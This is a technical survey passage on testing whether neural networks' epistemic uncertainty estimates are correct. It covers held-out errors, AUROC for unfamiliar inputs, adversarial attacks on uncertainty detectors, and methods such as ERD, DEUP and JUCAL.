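A low mutual-information estimate is misleading if the model still has a lot to learn about the input. Agreement among the sampled models isn't enough to detect this, so a test needs something else, such as new labels or a different way of sampling the models.

### Errors on held-out labels

The simplest check compares the model's confidence with its accuracy on labelled examples it hasn't trained on. Suppose the model gives its chosen labels an average probability of 90%, with almost no mutual information. On 100 held-out examples, its accuracy should then be between 84% and 96%. An accuracy of 50%, as in the example of mushroom clusters unrelated to toxicity, would show that the models' agreement was unwarranted.

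A good result is weaker evidence, because held-out examples usually come from the same source as the training data, so a species missing from the training data is probably missing from them too. Errors on a small group, such as the dark-gilled mushrooms, can also disappear in the average unless someone checks that group separately.

Correlating the estimate with error across inputs is harder to interpret, because noise also causes errors. A model that predicts coin tosses is wrong half the time, and its mutual information should be zero. If the same model is wrong about a new mushroom species 20% of the time and has a mutual information of 0.3 nats, the estimate is higher where errors are rarer, yet both estimates may be right. Comparing only inputs with similar average entropy helps. Among those, inputs with higher mutual information should have more errors.

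Confident errors can also arise for reasons that have little to do with the parameters. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) points to label shift, where the classes become more or less common after training but each class looks the same as before. If half of the training mushrooms were poisonous but only a tenth of those in the forest are, a predicted 80% chance that a mushroom is poisonous should be 31%. The remedy is to correct the predictions for the new class frequencies, which existing methods can estimate without labels.

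### Tasks with known answers

On an artificial task, the researcher chooses the noise and can compare the aleatoric estimate with it. *Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping* (2026) uses a typical example, the curve $y = x^3$, with training inputs between −4 and 4. Only points with inputs between −2 and 2 are noisy, and the standard deviation of the noise rises from 0 to 20 across that range. The method's estimate followed the true noise closely, and the uncertainty it reported grew outside the training range.

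The first result measures accuracy, but we can only say that the second is in the right direction, because the task doesn't determine how uncertain a model should be at $x = 5$. That depends on which curves seemed plausible beforehand.

Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, fill this gap by choosing the prior as well. They take the inputs from 13 real datasets, draw a random function from a known prior, and use it to generate the outputs. This gives them the correct posterior over functions, which they call the reference posterior, and they can then compute how wrong a trained model should expect to be. For squared error, its expected loss at an input is

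$$\text{noise} \;+\; \mathrm{Var}\big[f(x)\big] \;+\; \big(\mathbb{E}[f(x)] - \hat f(x)\big)^2 ,$$

where $\hat f$ is the trained model and the mean and variance of $f$ come from the reference posterior. Wizgall and colleagues count both the second and third terms as epistemic.

In the two-weight mushroom model, suppose the training mushrooms, which all have a ring and spots, have an average toxin level of 2. The exact posterior predicts about 1 for a mushroom with only a ring, with a variance of 0.50. Now suppose every network in an ensemble has learned to use only the spots. They all predict 0 for this mushroom, so their disagreement is zero, but the epistemic part of the expected loss is about 1.5. Two thirds of that comes from the third term, which disagreement would not measure even if it equalled the posterior variance.

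This matches what Wizgall and colleagues found when they tested 17 methods. Most followed the posterior variance more closely than the full expected loss. The two that came closest to the true uncertainty both use Gaussian processes. All the tasks were regressions on tabular data, so the methods may rank differently for image classifiers.

### Ranking unfamiliar inputs

The most common test mixes familiar inputs with unfamiliar (out-of-distribution) ones and checks whether the unfamiliar ones get higher estimates. The usual score is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of unfamiliar inputs with estimates above a threshold against the share of familiar inputs above it, as the threshold falls from the highest estimate to the lowest.

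The area under the curve (AUROC) is the share of pairs, each with one familiar and one unfamiliar input, in which the unfamiliar input has the higher estimate, with ties counted as half. Suppose three familiar mushrooms have estimates of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05 nats and two unfamiliar ones have 0.03 and 0.10. The unfamiliar mushroom has the higher estimate in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. An AUROC near 0.5 can be a sign that the estimates barely vary or vary for the wrong reasons, but the measure can't show that every estimate is too low.

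A detector can also have a respectable AUROC and still raise many false alarms. Țifrea, Stavarache and Yang (2022), in *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement*, trained ordinary ensembles on half of the CIFAR-10 classes and tested them on photographs from the other half. The AUROC was 0.80, but a threshold low enough to catch 95% of the photographs from new classes would have raised false alarms on 61% of the familiar ones.

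The result depends heavily on the choice of unfamiliar inputs. An ordinary ensemble trained on all of CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 0.92 for house numbers, which look nothing like its training photographs. A new species that resembles known ones is a much harder and usually more relevant test.

Wizgall and colleagues make the more basic objection that a good score doesn't show that the epistemic estimate is correct, and even a perfect estimate might not score well. Average entropy, for instance, often detects unfamiliar images as well as mutual information does. An unfamiliar input can also be easy to classify. If every mushroom with a certain smell is edible, a new species with that smell may cause little uncertainty about its label.

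### Do new labels change the predictions too much?

Mutual information is a forecast about learning, so one can test it by collecting labels and measuring how much the model learns. The chain rule sets a limit. If $\mathcal{D}'$ is a set of new labelled examples, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}'}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}, \mathcal{D}')\,\|\,p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D})\big)\Big] = I(y; \mathcal{D}' \mid x, \mathcal{D}) \;\le\; I(y; \theta \mid x, \mathcal{D}).$$

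The left side is the average change in the prediction for $x$, measured by KL divergence. If the model's beliefs are right, this average cannot exceed the current mutual information, however many labels arrive.

Suppose a model gives a mushroom a 90% probability of being edible, with a mutual information of 0.002 nats. After 50 new labels, the probability falls to 50%. The KL divergence between the new prediction and the old one is 0.511 nats, about 250 times the mutual information. A quantity that is never negative can reach 250 times its mean at most one time in 250, so the model should have given such a large change a probability of at most 0.4%. One such change is strong evidence that the estimate was too low. Averaging the changes over many inputs chosen in advance is safer, because the same limit applies to the average.

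The test needs a control, since retraining a network changes its predictions even without new data. One control is to retrain on the old data with different random seeds and compare the resulting change in predictions with the change seen after adding new data. This is especially important for semi-supervised training, where Athiwaratkun and colleagues found that the predicted labels kept changing late in training.

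A small change doesn't prove that the estimate was right. A strong consistency loss on 10,000 unlabelled photographs may keep the predictions almost unchanged after 50 labels are added, even when the labels contradict them. The new labels also have to cover the doubtful cases. Labels for pale-gilled mushrooms won't show what the model has failed to learn about dark-gilled ones.

Heiss and colleagues report a related result for ensembles of text classifiers. With ten times as much training data, the estimated epistemic part fell on all six datasets for ensembles of 50 models and on five of the six for ensembles of five, while the aleatoric part usually showed no consistent decline. The estimates therefore responded to more data as they should, but the experiment doesn't show whether they were the right size, because it didn't compare them with how much the predictions changed.

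### Repeating the estimate with another sampler

If dropout gives an estimate near zero and an ensemble gives 0.3 nats for the same input, at least one is wrong. The comparison doesn't show which, because a sampler can introduce false disagreement as well as miss real disagreement. Toure and Stephens found that the method of approximating the posterior affected results on their tasks at least as much as the choice of uncertainty formula. Trying a second sampler is therefore usually a better check than trying a second formula.

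The second sampler should differ in whatever might have caused the false agreement. If the models share a pretrained checkpoint, adding dropout to it won't reveal features they all lack, but a separate pretraining run might. For a model trained on pseudo-labels, the natural comparison is an ensemble trained only on the labelled examples. That ensemble will probably disagree more, partly because it has learned less, so the inputs where the two estimates differ most are good candidates for labelling. Extracting sub-networks from a wide network takes less compute, but the search itself may create the disagreement.

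Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, trained a dropout network on handwritten digits and used a second network to compress the digits into a two-dimensional map. They turned each point of the map back into an image and computed its mutual information. Estimates were low near the training digits, as they should be, but the map also had "holes" far from the data where the network made confident predictions. In one hole, it confidently classified a meaningless shape as a 2. Pooling samples from several separately trained dropout networks raised the estimate in some of these holes.

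### Inputs chosen by an attacker

Smith and Gal wanted to detect adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. They suspected that such images lie away from natural ones, where a network has to extrapolate and its samples should disagree.

They tested this on photographs of cats and dogs, using a pretrained network with dropout near the end and 20 passes per image. Mutual information separated adversarial images from ordinary and randomly noisy ones with an AUROC between 0.53 and 0.73, depending on the attack. For the two stronger attacks, predictive entropy had an AUROC of 0.05 to 0.07, because the network was nearly always more confident about the adversarial images than the others. Smith and Gal concluded that mutual information was the only useful score of those they compared, though they didn't consider dropout a convincing defence by itself.

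Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, re-examined the result and found several errors in the published code, including a faulty crop of the noisy images and a softmax function applied twice. After they fixed the errors, detection was no better than random, and mutual information had no advantage over total uncertainty.

Mutual information is unlikely to help much here because it can't exceed the predictive entropy, as Smith and Gal noted. With two classes, if an attacker gets the averaged prediction to 99% for the wrong class, the mutual information is at most 0.056 nats. An attack that makes the network confidently wrong therefore lowers the estimate, even if the attacker isn't trying to lower it.

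Feng and colleagues then tested four ways of sampling models: dropout, mean-field variational inference, variational inference over predictions instead of weights, and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (a Markov chain method). Half the test images were ordinary and half were adversarial. The attacker had full access to the model and aimed for predictions that were wrong and confident.

They scored each detector by rejecting the most uncertain images first, in steps from 0% to 99%, and averaging the accuracy on the images that remained. Random rejection scores 50%. The best and worst possible scores are about 85% and 15%. Feng and colleagues give 87.5% and 12.5%, which would be correct if accuracy changed linearly with the share of images rejected.

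| Sampler | Digits | Clothing | CIFAR-10 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 60.2% | 41.3% | not tested |
| Dropout | 27.3% | 28.9% | 19.7% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 20.3% | 24.9% | 19.9% |
| Variational inference on predictions | 17.5% | 24.2% | 20.1% |

Only Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on digits did better than random rejection. In the other cases, the detectors mostly rejected the ordinary images and kept the adversarial ones. Attacks aimed only at accuracy were enough to cause most of this failure. These detectors used total uncertainty, so the table doesn't test mutual information directly, but mutual information must be close to zero whenever total uncertainty is.

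An attacker can also make unfamiliar inputs seem familiar. When Feng and colleagues altered images of house numbers to lower the uncertainty of networks trained on CIFAR-10, all three samplers they tested scored about 15%, the worst possible result. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) presents more general attacks that steer a model's whole predictive distribution. Small targeted changes stopped a variational network's uncertainty from separating familiar from unfamiliar inputs.

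More recent work leaves open whether some detectors can work, but calls for harder tests. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* notes that detectors often look convincing against fixed attacks but fail once the attacker knows how they work. Evidence for a detector should therefore include tests against an attack designed to defeat it.

*AdROD* (2026) reports a defence that withstood such a test. The defence uses a varied ensemble to detect objects for self-driving cars, and the attacker uses printed patches to hide an object from it. The researchers gave the attacker full knowledge of the system, including its rule for using disagreement, and had the attack reduce the ensemble's variance on the hidden object, but this didn't make the attack stronger. The result covers one system and one kind of attack, and it shows that the defence as a whole resisted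 the attack, not that its variance measures ignorance.

### Training for disagreement on new classes

Some repairs change the sampled models themselves, whereas EPIG keeps them and changes which information is measured. Unlabelled data can even help here. Țifrea, Stavarache and Yang use it to build an ensemble with regularized disagreement (ERD), whose members disagree about new classes but still agree about familiar ones.

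The method requires a labelled training set and an unlabelled pool that contains both familiar and new classes. It works as follows:

1. Train a classifier on the labelled examples.
2. Make several copies of it and choose a different class for each copy.
3. Give every example in the pool the copy's chosen class as its label, whatever the example shows.
4. Fine-tune each copy on the correctly labelled training set together with its artificially labelled pool.
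5. Stop when accuracy on held-out labelled examples is at its highest, usually after a few passes through the data.
6. Flag a test input as new if the copies' predictions for it are far apart on average.

Early stopping confines the disagreement to the new classes. Suppose the classes are edible, mildly toxic and deadly, and one copy trains with the whole pool labelled "edible". For a familiar deadly mushroom in the pool, this false label conflicts with many correctly labelled mushrooms that look the same. Networks tend to fit such conflicting labels late in training. A new species has no correct labels to conflict with, so the copy quickly learns to call it edible. Another copy, trained with the pool labelled "deadly", learns just as quickly to call it deadly. If training stops at the right time, the copies agree about the familiar mushroom but disagree about the new one.

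If each of the three copies gives a different class a probability of 0.9 for the new species and splits the rest equally among the other classes, the mutual information is 0.704 nats. Without early stopping, the copies would eventually disagree about familiar mushrooms too, and the estimate would be high everywhere.

The researchers prove that a suitable stopping time exists for a two-layer network if the data form well-separated clusters of similar size, with few false labels in each. Their experiments go well beyond these conditions. With ten classes, the theorem allows at most 2.8% false labels in a cluster. In the CIFAR-10 experiment with house numbers, each copy trained on about 4,000 correctly labelled photographs per class and 500 from the pool, so the share of false labels would be about 11% for most classes. The theorem doesn't explain why the method still worked.

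The table compares the AUROC of ERD, using three networks, with that of an ordinary ensemble of five. The binary classifier uses the same data more simply, learning to tell the labelled set from the unlabelled pool.

| Familiar classes | New images | Ordinary ensemble | Binary classifier | ERD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
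| House numbers 0–4 | House numbers 5–9 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Half of CIFAR-10 | Other half | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Half of CIFAR-100 | Other half | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.81 |

ERD did best where the new classes resembled the familiar ones. On a benchmark of medical images with unseen diseases, its average AUROC was 0.91, compared with 0.85 for the best earlier method. One other method slightly beat it on house numbers (0.96), but using that method requires knowing what share of the pool is new.

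The choice of score matters as much as the training. When Țifrea and colleagues scored ERD ensembles by predictive entropy instead of pairwise distance, the average AUROC fell from 0.94 to 0.77, and for CIFAR-100 with house numbers it was 0.36, worse than guessing. This is probably because five confident models with five different answers have a predictive entropy of only 1.61 nats, while a familiar photograph that confuses every model can reach 4.61 nats with 100 classes. Mutual information should avoid this problem because it subtracts the models' average entropy, but the researchers didn't test it.

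ERD repairs detection, but its disagreement no longer estimates how much the model would learn from a label. The copies are trained to disagree, so the 0.704 nats in the example reflects the artificial labels. The method also assumes that the pool contains some examples of whatever is new. If the pool contains no photographs of a new species, nothing in the training makes the copies disagree about it.

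### Random labels for each member

*Something for (Almost) Nothing* (Pitas and Arbel, 2023) describes a related method that gives each ensemble member a random label for every unlabelled image, with no two members getting the same label for the same image. Each member then trains on the correctly labelled images and its own randomly labelled ones. With ten members and ten classes, exactly one member gets the right label for each unlabelled image.

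The aim is better calibration, so that predictions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Pitas and Arbel trained ensembles of ten networks on 1,000 labelled and 5,000 unlabelled images. The average gap between confidence and accuracy shrank in all six combinations of network and dataset. It fell from 0.096 to 0.010 for a residual network on CIFAR-10, and from 0.301 to 0.155 for a small convolutional network on CIFAR-100. Accuracy hardly changed. On CIFAR-10, the improvement also held when they corrupted the test images with noise, blur and other distortions.

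The benefits shrank as the labelled set grew, and when labels were plentiful, forcing the members to learn random labels made calibration worse. The experiments also tuned the settings on 5,000 labelled images, which someone with only the 1,000 labels used for training wouldn't have.

The theory behind the method explains only a small part of the gain. Pitas and Arbel prove an upper bound on the ensemble's test loss that falls as the members' predictions vary more. With ten members and ten classes, this variation can lower the bound by at most 0.045 nats, but the measured log loss of the residual network on CIFAR-10 fell by 0.265. The random labels may also have made each member less overconfident.

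A method can improve calibration without improving the mutual-information estimate. If all ten members fitted their random labels perfectly, the mutual information would be 2.303 nats, the highest possible value, for every unlabelled image. BALD could not choose between the images, just as it could not if every estimate were zero. In practice, the weight on the random labels limits this effect. Pitas and Arbel report a quantity called mutual information, but it measures how much knowing one member's predicted label helps predict another's, so a lower value means more disagreement.

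### Distance from the training features

Another approach avoids disagreement altogether and measures how unusual an input's features are. The Mahalanobis distance, the method that gave Mucsányi and colleagues their least correlated estimates, is a common choice. Let $h(x)$ be the features from some layer of a trained network, $m_c$ their average over the training examples of class $c$, and $\Sigma$ their covariance within classes. The score is the squared distance to the nearest class:

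$$d(x) = \min_c\; \big(h(x) - m_c\big)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\, \big(h(x) - m_c\big).$$

The covariance adjusts for how much each feature normally varies. A deviation of 1 adds 100 to the score if the feature's standard deviation within each class is 0.1, but only 1 if the standard deviation is 1. The score reflects density if each class's features form a single cloud of roughly the same elliptical shape.

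This approach also assumes that the features preserve the differences that matter. In Țifrea and colleagues' experiments, the Mahalanobis method recognised house numbers as unfamiliar almost perfectly for networks trained on CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of 0.99. For the held-out half of the CIFAR-10 classes, it reached only 0.79, even though they tuned it on examples of those classes. When they tuned it on the unlabelled mixture instead, it fell to 0.64. The ordinary ensemble scored 0.80 on these held-out classes.

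Semi-supervised training can make this score misleadingly low too. If a consistency loss pulls the features of every unlabelled image onto some class's average, as happened in Williams and colleagues' driving scenes, all the distances become small. Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Processes, one of the two best methods in Wizgall and colleagues' comparison, are designed to prevent this. They restrict the network's layers so that different inputs keep different features, and use an approximate Gaussian process as the last layer.

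### Predicting the error

*DEUP*, short for direct epistemic uncertainty prediction, trains a second model to predict the first model's loss. The second model learns from examples that the first hadn't trained on, so it can find regions where the first model is confidently wrong. If $e(x)$ is the predicted loss and $a(x)$ is an estimate of the noise, the epistemic estimate is

$$u(x) = e(x) - a(x).$$

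The logistic regression that couldn't learn the rule about rings and white spots had a mutual information close to zero, but its log loss on new mushrooms was 0.693 nats. The labels contain no noise, so the correct value of $u$ is also 0.693 nats.

The method depends on estimating the noise, $a(x)$, independently of the model. If we used the logistic regression's average entropy for $a(x)$, the subtraction would give zero and hide the problem again. Several independent labels for the same mushroom would provide a better estimate, because disagreement among reliable experts about identical inputs can't come from the model.

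The error predictor must also generalise to the inputs people will use it on. A single held-out loss is noisy, and an error predictor trained on familiar species may predict a low loss for a new species. *DEUP* therefore lets the error predictor use other signals, such as a density estimate or the variance of an ensemble.

Wizgall and colleagues raise another objection to defining epistemic uncertainty as excess error. A model may happen to be right about a species it has never seen. Its excess error is then zero, even though nothing in its data justified the prediction, and a perfectly accurate error predictor would assign that prediction no uncertainty. This is a fair objection to the definition, but it matters less to someone who only wants to know which predictions will be wrong.

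### Calibrating both kinds of uncertainty

Ordinary calibration adjusts the total uncertainty with one number, called a temperature, which makes every prediction more or less confident. It can't correct a model that overestimates noise and underestimates its own ignorance. *JUCAL*, the method of Heiss and colleagues, uses two numbers. If $f_m$ is the vector of logits from ensemble member $m$ and $\bar f$ is the average over the members, the calibrated prediction of member $m$ is

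$$p_m = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{\bar f + c_2\,(f_m - \bar f)}{c_1}\right).$$

Raising $c_1$ makes each member less confident, and raising $c_2$ makes the members' predictions differ more. The method tries many pairs of values and keeps the one that gives the averaged prediction the lowest log loss on a labelled calibration set.

For example, suppose two members give a mushroom probabilities of 0.7 and 0.4 of being poisonous, which gives a mutual information of 0.046 nats. Setting $c_2 = 3$ and leaving $c_1$ at 1 moves the probabilities to 0.89 and 0.16 and raises the mutual information to 0.300 nats. The same setting has little effect where the members already almost agree, so $c_2$ can increase uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs without making the model much less confident about familiar ones.

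Heiss and colleagues tested the method on twelve text-classification datasets (six tasks, each with a full and a reduced training set). The method reduced the log loss of ensembles of five by up to 30%. On most datasets and measures, a calibrated ensemble of five beat an uncalibrated ensemble of 50 while using about a tenth of the compute to run. The ensembles drew on five families of pretrained language models, so the method probably had more disagreement to rescale than it would with copies of a single checkpoint.

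The method assumes that the same two constants suit every input, and that the calibration examples show how disagreement relates to error on the inputs that matter. If the calibration set contains only familiar species, we can only guess the right value of $c_2$ for new ones. The fit also uses only the averaged prediction, so it provides no direct evidence about which part of the uncertainty is epistemic.

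*JUCAL* can't restore disagreement that training has removed. If all the members have the same logits, $f_m - \bar f$ is zero and $c_2$ has no effect. Suppose they all assign 90% probability to their predicted class in the two mushroom clusters that are unrelated to toxicity, but only half of those predictions are right. Calibration can correct this overconfidence only by raising $c_1$ until every prediction is close to 50%. The total uncertainty is then accurate, at 0.693 nats, but the decomposition counts all of it as aleatoric, and the mutual information is still zero.
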